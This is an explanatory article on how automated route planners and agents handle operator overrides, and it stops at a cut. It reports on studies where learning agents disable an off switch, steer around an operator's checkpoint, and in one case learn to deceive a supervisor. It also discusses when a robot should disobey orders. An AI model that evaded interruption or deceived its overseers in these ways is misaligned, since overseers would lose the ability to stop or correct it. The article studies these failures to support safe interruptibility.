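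Taking over requires a handover to the operator and another back to the automated system. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that it would be unsafe to ask a remote operator to take control within seconds at high speed. The vehicle should be moving at less than 10 mph or have already pulled over.

To hand control back, the operator needs to know when the vehicle can drive itself again. Participants in an earlier trial with automated trucks were unsure when this was, so Colley and colleagues' interface displayed a message when the vehicle was ready.

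The planner also needs information about what happened while the operator was driving. If the operator drives from S to B and hands back control there without explaining the detour, the undo problem returns, because turning round is still quicker. They would have to drive more than half a minute past B before it no longer was. A better handover would show the operator the planner's next route before the van starts to follow it, and let them forbid a road.

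### Checkpoints in software agents

A language-model agent can usually stop between two actions without blocking a road. Resuming correctly is harder, so developers save copies of the agent's state, called checkpoints.

According to LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, a developer divides the agent's work into blocks of code called nodes and puts an interrupt inside one of them. When the agent reaches the interrupt, the framework saves the state, shows the person a question or a proposed action, and waits indefinitely. The interrupt then returns the person's reply, and the work continues.

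However, the framework resumes from the beginning of the node, so any code before the interrupt runs again. If a node books a delivery slot and then asks the dispatcher to approve the route, resuming it books a second slot. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. It also advises rechecking prices, stock and policies after a long pause. A route planner should also recheck road closures.

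A pause may not stop everything the agent is doing. Strands Agents' *Interrupts* explains that in this other framework, tools running at the same time as the interrupted one still finish their work. An operator who has paused one action may reasonably believe the whole agent has stopped.

Some agents also let the user go back to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves one before each user request and can restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring the files alone removes the rejected work but keeps the discussion of what was wrong with it. Restoring both removes the discussion too, so if the user sends the same request again, the agent may well produce the same work. Claude Code puts the old request back in the input box, where the user can edit it before sending.

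Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo everything. It can't recall a sent email, and Claude Code's checkpoints leave out most edits by its helper agents and files that the agent changed through shell commands.

### Rolling back to the first conflict

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for how far an agent should go back when a user changes an instruction partway through a task. The paper sorts actions into four classes.

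| Class | Meaning | Example | Cost if it conflicts with the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file | Usually small |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action can make it acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction | Always more than zero |
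| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Settling a payment | The agent cannot fully meet the instruction |

Their "idempotent" is narrower than LangChain's, since it covers only actions that change nothing.

Suppose the agent has taken n steps when the new instruction arrives. It chooses a step k to return to, keeps the steps up to k, and reverses or compensates for the later ones. The adaptation cost is C_comp + C_waste, where C_comp is the cost of the compensating actions and C_waste is the cost of the discarded steps.

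The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, step i, and returns to the step before it, k = i − 1. Keeping step i would keep the conflict, and going back further would discard and compensate for more work than necessary. This assumes that going back further never reduces the work discarded or the compensation needed, and that only compensable and irreversible actions can make the earlier work incompatible with the instruction.

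Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of simulated office tasks: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. Each task took 12 to 15 steps, and the researchers varied the share of available tools that were idempotent or reversible (100%, 75%, 50% or 25%). In one case, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. The agent kept eight earlier steps, compensated for the proposal and replanned the rest.

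The main experiment ran DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, 1,008 times, with 144 runs for each of seven methods. A second copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5. These are five of the seven methods.

| Method | Average quality | Wasted steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the new instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Roll back to just before the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
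| Add the instruction and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as rolling back, and the quality of the results was similar. In a wider set of runs, rolling back scored 0.11 points worse on quality, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 points worse to 0.05 points better.

### How far the result goes

The claim that some instructions become impossible to satisfy follows from the definitions. Nothing can make up for an irreversible action, so an agent that has taken one in conflict with an instruction cannot fully comply. But the definition also includes actions whose compensation merely costs too much, and "impossible" is too strong for those. The hard part is deciding which actions are irreversible, partly because the answer can change with time. For example, a hotel booking might become irreversible at six in the evening.

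The size of the saving depended heavily on timing. The new instruction always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so the rule had to discard at most one step, while a restart also discarded all the preparation. When the researchers varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the language model, a restart wasted 7.67 steps at the latest point and rolling back wasted 2.10, a ratio of less than four. Although rolling back wasted fewer steps, it took more computing in the main experiment, using about 137,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per run, against 117,000 for a restart.

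The evidence on quality is weaker. On Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07, restarting 2.48 and ignoring the instruction 2.08. The paper's breakdown of the DeepSeek runs by reversibility is also hard to reconcile with its overall score. Adding the instruction and carrying on scored between 2.78 and 3.70 at the four levels of reversibility, which cannot average to the reported 2.78 if the runs were evenly divided. In that breakdown, rolling back scored higher than carrying on at only one level. All the tools were simulated, so no real recipient had read the email before the correction arrived.

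The most serious weakness for a route planner is that the search for conflicts skips reversible actions. When all the tools are reversible, the search finds nothing to roll back, so the method is effectively the same as adding the instruction and carrying on. Both methods scored 3.70 at that level and a restart scored 3.93, although a gap that small could be chance.

Suppose, for example, that an agent controlling the van turns at A onto the road to G, drives for a minute and then messages the customer with an arrival time. The dispatcher now forbids that road. The turn was the first mistake, but the rollback rule's search skips it because it is reversible, and finds the message instead. The agent sends the customer a correction and replans with the van still heading for the water. A capable planner may notice where the van is and turn it round, but the rule has still treated the turn as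 compatible with the new instruction.

Checking reversible actions as well would catch the turn but require more calls to the language model. The agent could then send the van back to A and on through B, reaching G in 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 minutes. But it shouldn't reverse every conflicting move automatically. If the van has just reached A when the dispatcher says it should have gone by way of B, returning to S and taking S-B-G would take 4 + 12 = 16 minutes, while continuing from A through B would take only 10. Zhai and colleagues' adaptation cost doesn't capture this difference because it leaves out the work of finishing the task. A vehicle's planner should drop the rejected part of the plan and compare new routes from the vehicle's current position.

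## Reading an override as evidence about what the operator knows or wants

To drop the rejected part of a plan, the planner has to work out which part the operator was rejecting. The order "Drive to B" doesn't mention the road from A to G, but it makes some explanations more likely than others. A dispatcher has much more reason to send the van to B after hearing that the road is flooded than when they know it is clear. Losey and colleagues treat a push on a robot arm as evidence, and a planner can treat the order the same way if it has a set of hypotheses about what the operator knows or wants, a model of how the operator would choose under each one, and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each hypothesis is given the order.

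### Inferring a flood from one turn

Suppose the planner has two hypotheses: the road from A to G takes 5 minutes, as on the map, or 20 minutes because of a flood. Before the override, the planner assigns the flood a probability of 0.1.

The operator at S can send the van to A or to B. If the road is clear, the best route takes 9 minutes if the van goes to A first and 11 if it goes to B first, so choosing B adds 2 minutes. If the road is flooded, the best route through A is S-A-B-G, which takes 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 minutes, while S-B-G takes 12, so choosing B saves 2 minutes.

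Operators make mistakes, so the model has them pick the quicker option usually but not always:

P(operator chooses B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × minutes saved by B))

The number β sets how reliable the operator is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the operator almost always picks the quicker option. With β = 1, the operator chooses B with probability 0.88 if the road is flooded and 0.12 if it is clear. Bayes' rule weights each of these by the prior probability of its hypothesis:

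P(flood, given B) = (0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12) ≈ 0.45

The expected time from A to G is then 5 + 15 × 0.45, or about 11.8 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for a less reliable operator, with β = 0.25.

| | Before the override | After it, β = 1 | After it, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Expected minutes from A to G | 6.5 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
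| B-A-G today (B-G takes 8) | 8.5 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| S-A-G tomorrow (S-B-G takes 12) | 10.5 | 15.8 | 11.3 |

With β = 1, the planner avoids the road today and tomorrow. With β = 0.25, it keeps to B-G today but goes back to S-A-G tomorrow. The same evidence can justify changing one trip but not making a lasting change, because the alternatives differ. For a van already at B, avoiding the road adds one minute on the old map, so it is worthwhile if the flood probability is above 1 in 15. For a van at S, it adds three minutes, so the probability must be above 1 in 5.

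The first column shows that the planner's decision depends heavily on the prior. With a 10% prior chance of a flood, the planner would have kept the van on B-G today even if it had learned nothing from the override. With a prior of 0.02, it would keep the van on B-G if β = 1 but send it back through A if β = 0.25, which would recreate the undo problem.

Tomorrow's figures also hold only if the flood is still there. If a flooded road has a 75% chance of still being flooded a day later, and dry roads stay dry, the probability of flooding falls from 0.45 today to 0.34 tomorrow, 0.25 the day after and 0.19 on the third day. The planner starts using the road again on that third day, so the override expires without anybody setting a date.

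With β = 0.25 and a flood that lasts, a second override the next morning would instead raise the probability to 0.23 and the expected time to 8.5 minutes, enough for the planner to avoid the road from S. But this calculation treats the two overrides as independent, and the dispatcher may be acting twice on one mistaken report. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier work on robots for a similar assumption, since the corrections a person makes during one task are often connected.

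Expected minutes are a poor measure of danger, too. With β = 0.25, the planner would send tomorrow's van down a road with a 15% chance of being under water to save about 40 seconds. If the water could wreck the van, the penalty for a flood should be far higher than 20 minutes, or the planner should treat the road as closed (a hard constraint) once the probability of flooding passes some limit.

The arithmetic would be the same if the second hypothesis were that the driver dislikes the road as much as 15 extra minutes of driving, but the planner should then change only that driver's routes. A single override can't show whether the driver knows something the planner doesn't or just prefers another road, though another driver's choice at the same junction might.

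### Learning preferences from taxi routes

With many trips to learn from, a planner can estimate how drivers weigh different kinds of road. Inferring an objective from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They assumed that a driver's preference for a route depends on a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and looked for weights that explained the routes drivers took.

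The difficulty is that many sets of weights fit. If every weight is zero, all routes are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of the observed trips. Of all the distributions that do, they chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond what the match requires. It has a simple form:

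P(route) ∝ exp(−cost of the route)

Routes of equal cost get equal probability, and the probability falls exponentially as the cost rises. To fit the weights, a program compares the features of the drivers' routes with those the model predicts. If the drivers used more motorway than predicted, the program lowers the cost of motorway miles. It repeats the comparison and adjustment until the predicted features match the drivers'.

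The flood calculation used a junction-by-junction model, which compares the best onward route from each turning. Ziebart and colleagues compare whole routes instead. In their example, three routes are equally good, and two of them start along the same road. A junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each because of where the roads divide, while the whole-route model gives each route a third.

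The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers over 12 weeks. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, the researchers fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The table shows how well the model and three others predicted the routes the drivers took.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
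|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction by junction, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain over the fastest route is useful, but nearly half the trips still fell short of a 90% match. The model represented each road only by its type, speed and number of lanes, plus the turns between roads. It can therefore make predictions for streets that no driver in the data had used, but it can't represent a flood on one particular road. Ziebart and colleagues left weather, time of day and road-specific features to future work, giving the example of a steep road that drivers avoid in winter. A planner limited to their features might respond to the dispatcher's override by penalizing every road of the same type as A-G.

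### Learning from a correction during the task

Taxi data consist of complete routes, whereas an override interrupts a route partway and usually replaces only a piece of it. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, worked on this problem with a robot arm. When a person pushes the arm, their method bends the rest of the planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person intended. It then updates the weights of the objective and replans at once:

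new weights = old weights + α × (features of the intended path − features of the planned path)

The number α sets how far one correction moves the weights, which in this formula are rewards, so a cost has a negative weight.

Suppose the van's objective is total minutes plus w times the minutes spent on low-lying roads, with w starting at zero. S-A-G has 5 low-lying minutes and S-B-G has none. If α is 0.05 and the weight on total minutes stays fixed, a correction from S-A-G to S-B-G raises w by 0.25. B-A-G then counts as 8.25 minutes, so a van at B takes B-G. But S-A-G counts as only 10.25, and a van at S avoids the flooded road only after three such corrections. As in the Bayesian example, a small update keeps the van on the operator's route today, but tomorrow's plan from S still uses the flooded road.

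This depends on the planner having the whole intended route. If it receives only "drive to B" and completes the route with its own quickest continuation, the result is S-B-A-G. That route has the same 5 low-lying minutes as the rejected one, so the difference is zero and w doesn't change. Bending the path smoothly works for an arm moving through open space, but it has no obvious equivalent on a road network. Trautman (2016), in *Integrating High Level and Low Level Planning*, proposed keeping several complete routes as candidates and using an operator's joystick movements to update the probability of each, but reported no experiment. A move towards B would favour both S-B-A-G and S-B-G, so the planner would still need another way to choose between them.

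Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with 10 people. The robot carried a cup but tilted it, held it too high above the table or moved it over a laptop, and participants had to push the arm to correct it. In a comparison condition, the arm yielded to each push and then returned to its original path. When the robot learned from the pushes, people used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got a result closer to the one they wanted. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable.

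The conditions were favourable because the researchers told the participants what the robot should do, and the robot considered only its speed and the one feature that needed correcting. A planner on a real road network would have to identify the relevant feature among many. Bajcsy and colleagues also left open when a lesson from one task should carry over to the next, so their study does not show whether a correction to the van's route today should affect its route tomorrow.

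An operator's correction may also improve the plan without being the best option. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, showed that a system can still learn from such corrections. In coactive learning, the system proposes an option, the user returns a better one, and the system changes its weights by the difference between the two options' features, much as the robot arm did.

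Their guarantee limits regret, the gap in value between the system's proposal and the best one, provided each correction closes at least a fixed fraction of that gap. Suppose the road is flooded and the planner proposes S-A-G, which would take 24 minutes, when the best route takes 12. A dispatcher who only notices when the van reaches A can still divert it to B, for a total of 14 minutes, which closes 10 minutes of the 12-minute gap. If the user's value is a weighted sum of features in the model, the average regret over T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Halving that bound takes four times as many rounds, so the result is more useful for a dispatcher's lasting preferences than for a flood that drains in two days.

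Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether people's ordinary behaviour provides corrections of this kind. They used records of 16 students answering questions with Google and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. Human assessors rated the new list better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. An override takes more effort than a click, so it may be a clearer sign, but we can't tell from web searches how often a dispatcher's route is better than the planner's.

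### Obeying the order or acting on the inference

In the example with β = 0.25, the van reaches B only because the planner obeys first and infers afterwards. A planner that acted only on its inference would compare the routes while the van was still at S, find that S-A-G takes 11.3 minutes on average and S-B-G takes 12, and drive to A despite the order.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows the true objective and gives a robot a series of orders, each of which the robot can follow or disregard. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes. A robot that always obeys carries out the mistaken orders too, while one that infers the objective from all the orders so far can spot an order that doesn't fit and do what the person would have preferred.

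"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the best robot that infers what a person wants from their orders does at least as well on average in every round as a robot that simply obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. The less reliable the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although unreliable orders also make it slower to learn what the person wants. For example, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

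The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct and that one round doesn't affect the next. The second assumption fails for routes because a van's position carries over from one decision to the next. An incorrect model of the person is a bigger problem. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that the person cared about from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient one. They concluded that designers should err towards including too many features in the model.

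They also found that a maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order it receives if any hypothesis makes that order the best choice. Such a robot adopts whichever hypothesis makes the order most probable and ignores the prior. With β = 0.25, the order to go to B has a probability of 0.62 if the road is flooded and 0.38 if it is clear, so this planner would assume a flood and drive to B.

A robot can test whether its model is missing features by obeying its first ten orders and computing, for each one, what it would have done had it seen only that order. If the model is adequate, the robot's choice should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one that always acted on what it inferred, and it did equally well when no features were missing.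 In the off-switch game, a model of a robot that a person may shut down, the robot's obedience also depends on how reliable the person is.

The case for obeying the dispatcher's immediate move is strong because the possible losses are very unequal. Obeying delays the van by at most 3 minutes if the road is clear, whereas disobeying puts it in the water if the road is flooded. The planner can still use inference to choose the route from B and tomorrow's plan, since the order covered neither.

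### When the true reason is missing

If the dispatcher sent the van to B only to collect a parcel and the road from A to G is clear, a planner that considers only the two road hypotheses still raises the probability of a flood to 0.45 when β = 1. Its routes then waste 1 minute today and 3 minutes on each later trip from S. If no other vehicle reports on the road, avoiding it also keeps the planner from getting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

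The planner can add the missing explanation, a parcel at B, with a prior of 0.3. A parcel there would make the dispatcher certain to send the van to B. If the prior for a flood stays at 0.1, the override raises the probability of a flood only to 0.19, which is just low enough for the planner to go back to S-A-G tomorrow.

The probabilities of the listed hypotheses always add up to one, even when the correct hypothesis is missing, so tracking them carefully can't replace it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, suggested estimating β from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. If some hypothesis explains a correction well, the estimate of β is high and the robot learns as usual. If none does, the estimate is low, and the robot treats the correction as mostly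 noise and barely changes its objective.

In their example, a robot arm carries a cup, and its objective includes the cup's distance to the table but not the cup's angle. A person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright. With a fixed β, the robot attributes the pushes to the table distance, learns a false preference and starts to oscillate. With an estimated β, it compares each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the table distance by the same amount. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to move the cup closer to the table, so β comes out low and the robot barely changes the weight on table distance. This avoids the false preference, though the robot still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright.

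The van could use a similar check. Suppose the dispatcher orders the route S-A-B-G, which takes 14 minutes. S-B-G takes 12 minutes whether or not the road is flooded, so neither hypothesis explains the order. Perhaps there is a parcel at A and a flood beyond it. A planner that acted only on the travel times it had inferred would never follow this order, however often the dispatcher repeated it. The planner would do better to obey, leave its estimate of the flood unchanged and ask the dispatcher for the reason.

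The check fails for the parcel at B because a flood explains that order well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something that isn't among the hypotheses and still give input that fits one of them. More varied corrections may eventually expose the mistake, but asking the dispatcher would expose it immediately.

### When a choice carries no information

The planner can't learn anything from some choices, even if the true reason is on its list. If the dispatcher sends every van to B each morning to refuel, the order would be the same whether or not the road is flooded, so the probability of a flood stays at 0.1. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this point about evacuations in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*. In their model, a planner recommends routes to groups of travellers, who either follow the recommendation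 or take their usual route. When the recommended route is the usual one, the planner observes which road people took but can't tell whether they were following its advice. It learns about their willingness to comply only when it recommends a different route to some of them.

The same problem arises when the operator doesn't override. With β = 1, a planner that treats an unchallenged trip along S-A-G as the operator's choice of A would lower its probability of a flood from 0.1 to 0.015. One such trip exactly cancels the effect of one override. This update is reasonable if the dispatcher was watching and knew about the road. If the dispatcher was busy with another van, the planner has counted inattention as approval. The planner should therefore update on an unchallenged trip only when there is some sign that a person reviewed the route.

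Guo and colleagues also interpret refusals differently from the flood example. Their planner predicts compliance from a route's relative travel time, its familiarity, current congestion and how well past recommendations turned out. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate how much each factor matters. A refusal therefore changes its estimates of the travellers, while its estimate of the road comes from incident alarms and measured travel times. This is sensible if people refuse mainly out of habit and the sensors are good. If a dispatcher refuses a route because of a flood that no sensor has reported, such a planner would predict less compliance from the dispatcher and continue to treat the road as clear.

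In simulations on highway data from Eastern Massachusetts, updating the estimates during the evacuation reduced the total score by 2.8% to 3.3% compared with keeping the initial ones. The score combined travel time with a penalty for people who hadn't arrived by the end, so lower is better. The updates covered compliance, road conditions and the record of past recommendations together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from interpreting people's choices.

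### When people step in

The flood calculation assumes that the operator compares the options at the moment of the override. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, compared such assumptions with the behaviour of eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. People took over after progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. The moves just before a takeover were almost as good as the rest, measured against a well-trained reference policy, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad moves.

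A driver who turns off after ten minutes of crawling traffic may be reacting to the road behind, but a planner using the junction model would penalize the road ahead. A better model would include how the trip had been going. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one in which a takeover becomes more likely when recent progress falls below a threshold. When they used it to rank six learning algorithms, the ranking matched the one from tests with eight people. That is encouraging, but the samples are small, and moving objects with a robot arm may not resemble dispatching.

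People's corrections were also worse than the reference policy's actions and their own demonstrations of the whole task. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore had the robot treat a correction as worth trying, with a bonus that fades as takeovers become rarer, and judge it by whether the task succeeds. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that relies on the correction even less. It gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over, penalizing what it was doing, and doesn't require the person's replacement to be nearly optimal. For the van, this would count against heading for A without assuming that B was the best alternative.

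How far to extend a correction is a separate problem. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, predict where the robot would have gone next and assume that the person would have made the same correction at each of the next L steps. If L is too small, the robot doesn't learn about dangerous situations further along, but if L is too large, it applies the correction where the person would have done something else. Their analysis bounds the robot's shortfall by the sum of these two errors and an optimisation error, so the best L is a compromise between the first two. In simulated driving and robot tasks, the method needed fewer human demonstrations than earlier methods.

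The van's next stop on the rejected route would have been A. If the planner extends the dispatcher's "go to B" by one step, it will also send a van at A towards B. That is right if the road from A to G is flooded. But if the dispatcher was avoiding roadworks between S and A, the planner would send a van already at A on a 10-minute route to G when the direct road takes 5.

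## Whether a planner gains by avoiding interruption

A planner that learns from past overrides can also predict future ones, and it may then favour routes where they are less likely. Suppose an operator at junction A sends some vans back through B, and the planner can't tell in advance which ones. A van that gets past A reaches G in 9 minutes, while a diverted van drives S-A-B-G, which takes 14. If the operator diverts vans with probability p, the expected time through A is:

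9 × (1 − p) + 14 × p = 9 + 5p

S-B-G takes 12 minutes and has no operator on it, so it is faster on average once p exceeds 0.6. At p = 0.7, the route through A averages 12.5 minutes, so the planner sends every van through B.

The planner reaches this result without aiming to resist the operator, or even having a record that an operator exists. If it estimates travel times from completed trips, the diversions raise the average travel time for vans heading for A, much as slow traffic lights would.

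The operator may want the planner to avoid A. If the road from A to G is usually flooded, S-B-G saves the van a trip to A and back. But suppose a lane also leaves the road before A and joins the road to G beyond the operator, just before the flood. On the planner's map this route takes 10 minutes from S to G, so it beats the route through A once p exceeds 0.2. The vans then reach the flood without passing the operator, who would have turned them back.

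### Choosing a route the driver is less likely to interrupt

Some researchers have deliberately made predicted takeovers part of route planning. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) first showed 100 people online videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. For each of nine incidents, participants said whether they would take over and then rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7. People with more trust took over less, and their trust tended to rise when they let the car deal with the incident.

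The planner used these answers to predict takeovers along each possible route, and chose the route with the highest expected reward.

| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Oncoming truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car copes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner earned a reward of 5 for an empty stretch of road. It earned nothing for manual driving because the researchers wanted drivers to be free to read or use a phone.

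Twenty-two people then used a driving simulator. Half took the route chosen by this planner, and half took one from a planner that ignored trust when predicting takeovers. The first group took over less often and earned a higher total reward, a difference significant at the 1% level. They also tended to say the route suited how they would like to drive.

The higher reward is not separate evidence, though, because drivers could lose points only by taking over. Sheng and colleagues assumed that the car could handle every incident. Both routes had one pedestrian, one obstacle, one oncoming truck and one empty stretch, so a driver who never took over would score 11 on either. The routes differed in order. The trust-based route began with the truck and ended with the pedestrian, and the other route did the reverse. Drivers on the trust-based route had therefore seen the car deal with easier incidents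 before it reached the hardest one.

This is helpful if the car can cope, since an unnecessary takeover gives the driver work and worry, but it becomes a way of evading supervision if the car can't. With the rewards above, a car that copes with a fraction c of pedestrians earns 3c − 9(1 − c) on average. A takeover earns 0, so avoiding one is a loss on average when c is below 0.75. If c were 0.7 and the planner assumed it was 1, the planner would count each avoided takeover as a gain of 3 points when it was an average loss of 0.6. The error could not show up in the trust data, because ethics rules kept crashes and near-crashes out of the videos.

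A designer can check whether a planner gains by avoiding interruption by scoring the routes as if nobody ever took over. A route that still scores better has fewer or easier hazards. These two routes tie at 11, so the whole advantage came from drivers being less likely to take over.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Another approach is to keep interruptions from affecting what the planner learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot gets no reward for that trip. This lowers the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though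 its owner values the outdoor job more.

In their formal version, the robot follows its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) until the operator presses a button. With probability θ, the press makes it follow a fixed interruption policy instead, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. The robot is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again, despite learning from a history full of interruptions. The policy that earns the most reward given the interruptions generally does not meet this condition. Sheng and colleagues' planner seeks this kind of policy because it maximises reward given the takeovers it predicts.

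Whether a robot passes depends on which next move its learning rule assumes. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the total time that follows from a move by adding the time the move takes to the estimated time from there on. For that second part, Q-learning uses the best next move, while Sarsa uses the next move the robot actually makes. At A, the best next move is to drive to G, which takes 5 minutes, so Q-learning uses 5. If the operator diverts 70% of vans and a diverted van takes 10 minutes, the times Sarsa uses average 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5 minutes.

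| Learning rule | Estimated minutes from S through A | First move, given that S-B-G takes 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 4 + 5 = 9 | To A |
| Sarsa | 4 + 8.5 = 12.5 | To B |
| Sarsa, modified | 4 + 5 = 9 | To A |

Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to Sarsa. When the operator interrupts, the update uses a move drawn from the planner's own policy instead of the move the operator imposed. The vans then keep going to A, which keeps the operator's checkpoint in use but makes the average trip 12.5 minutes instead of 12.

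A planner that already has a map can do the equivalent by leaving expected diversions out of its travel-time estimates. The route through A then counts as 9 minutes and the lane that avoids the operator as 10, so the planner ranks the route through A ahead of the lane.

The guarantee requires the robot to keep trying every move, because otherwise it would never learn that the road from A to G takes 5 minutes. The operator's button therefore can't always work, so θ has to stay below 1 during learning and approach it only over time. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot ignores a fraction c/log t of presses at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, it would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes this rarer but leaves fewer chances to explore. Ignoring a press would be unacceptable on a flooded road, though a planner with a reasonable map has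 less need to learn by driving down it.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has specified the reward correctly, and they leave open whether every learning method can be modified in this way. Scheduled interruptions may need a different solution, because a robot that acts as if no interruption is coming has no reason to prepare for one. If someone shuts the robot down at 2 a.m. every night, for example, it should finish or secure its work beforehand.

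A safely interruptible planner can still treat an override as evidence if it separates the delay from the reason for it. The planner should not count the five extra minutes that a diversion causes against A. But if it infers that the road from A to G is flooded and takes 20 minutes, it should add that to the map. The best route through A then takes 14 minutes and the lane takes 25, so the planner chooses S-B-G because of the flood rather than because of the operator.

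### When the agent's actions are not its own

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) generalise this to any process that changes an agent's actions, including damage to the agent and filters that block unsafe moves. They distinguish two ways of avoiding such changes. An agent can steer towards situations where changes are less likely, as the van does when it avoids A, or alter its behaviour in its current situation to avoid triggering them.

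Langlois and Everitt show that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning, which earlier work had suggested was decisive, doesn't fully determine whether an agent ignores interruptions. On-policy methods such as Sarsa learn the value of the policy they are following, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn about a different one. A version of Sarsa that draws the next move from the agent's own policy is still on-policy, but it ends up ignoring interruptions just as Q-learning does.

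In the main experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. It could complete the task properly or gain one extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward, and the real task earned two points more than the simulated one. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the real task if the agent exploited the flaw. Other experiments used two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). One has an off switch that the agent can disable. The other has a bottle of whisky that gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random.

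| Learning method | Supervised task | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses the real task, exploits the flaw and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, own next move | The same | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, actual next move | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task | Yes | No |

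An evolution strategy searches for the policy with the highest total reward. It got the highest reward by deceiving the supervisor, and it learned to do so in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the methods that get caught arguably preferable, despite receiving less reward, because they make the faulty reward obvious.

In the last two columns, the agents that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they disregard the damage it does to their later moves. A designer can partly fix this by changing what the agent records. If the agent logs the move it intended and treats the stumble as part of the environment's response, it learns to avoid the whisky under Q-learning.

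The same choice can go wrong for a route planner. If the dispatcher turns a van from A towards B and the log records that the van drove to B, Q-learning is unaffected. If the log instead records that the van set off for G and took 10 minutes, the estimate for the road from A to G rises to 8.5 minutes, and the planner starts avoiding A. The log should therefore record an override as the move the vehicle made, marked as the operator's choice.

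### A reason to accept being stopped

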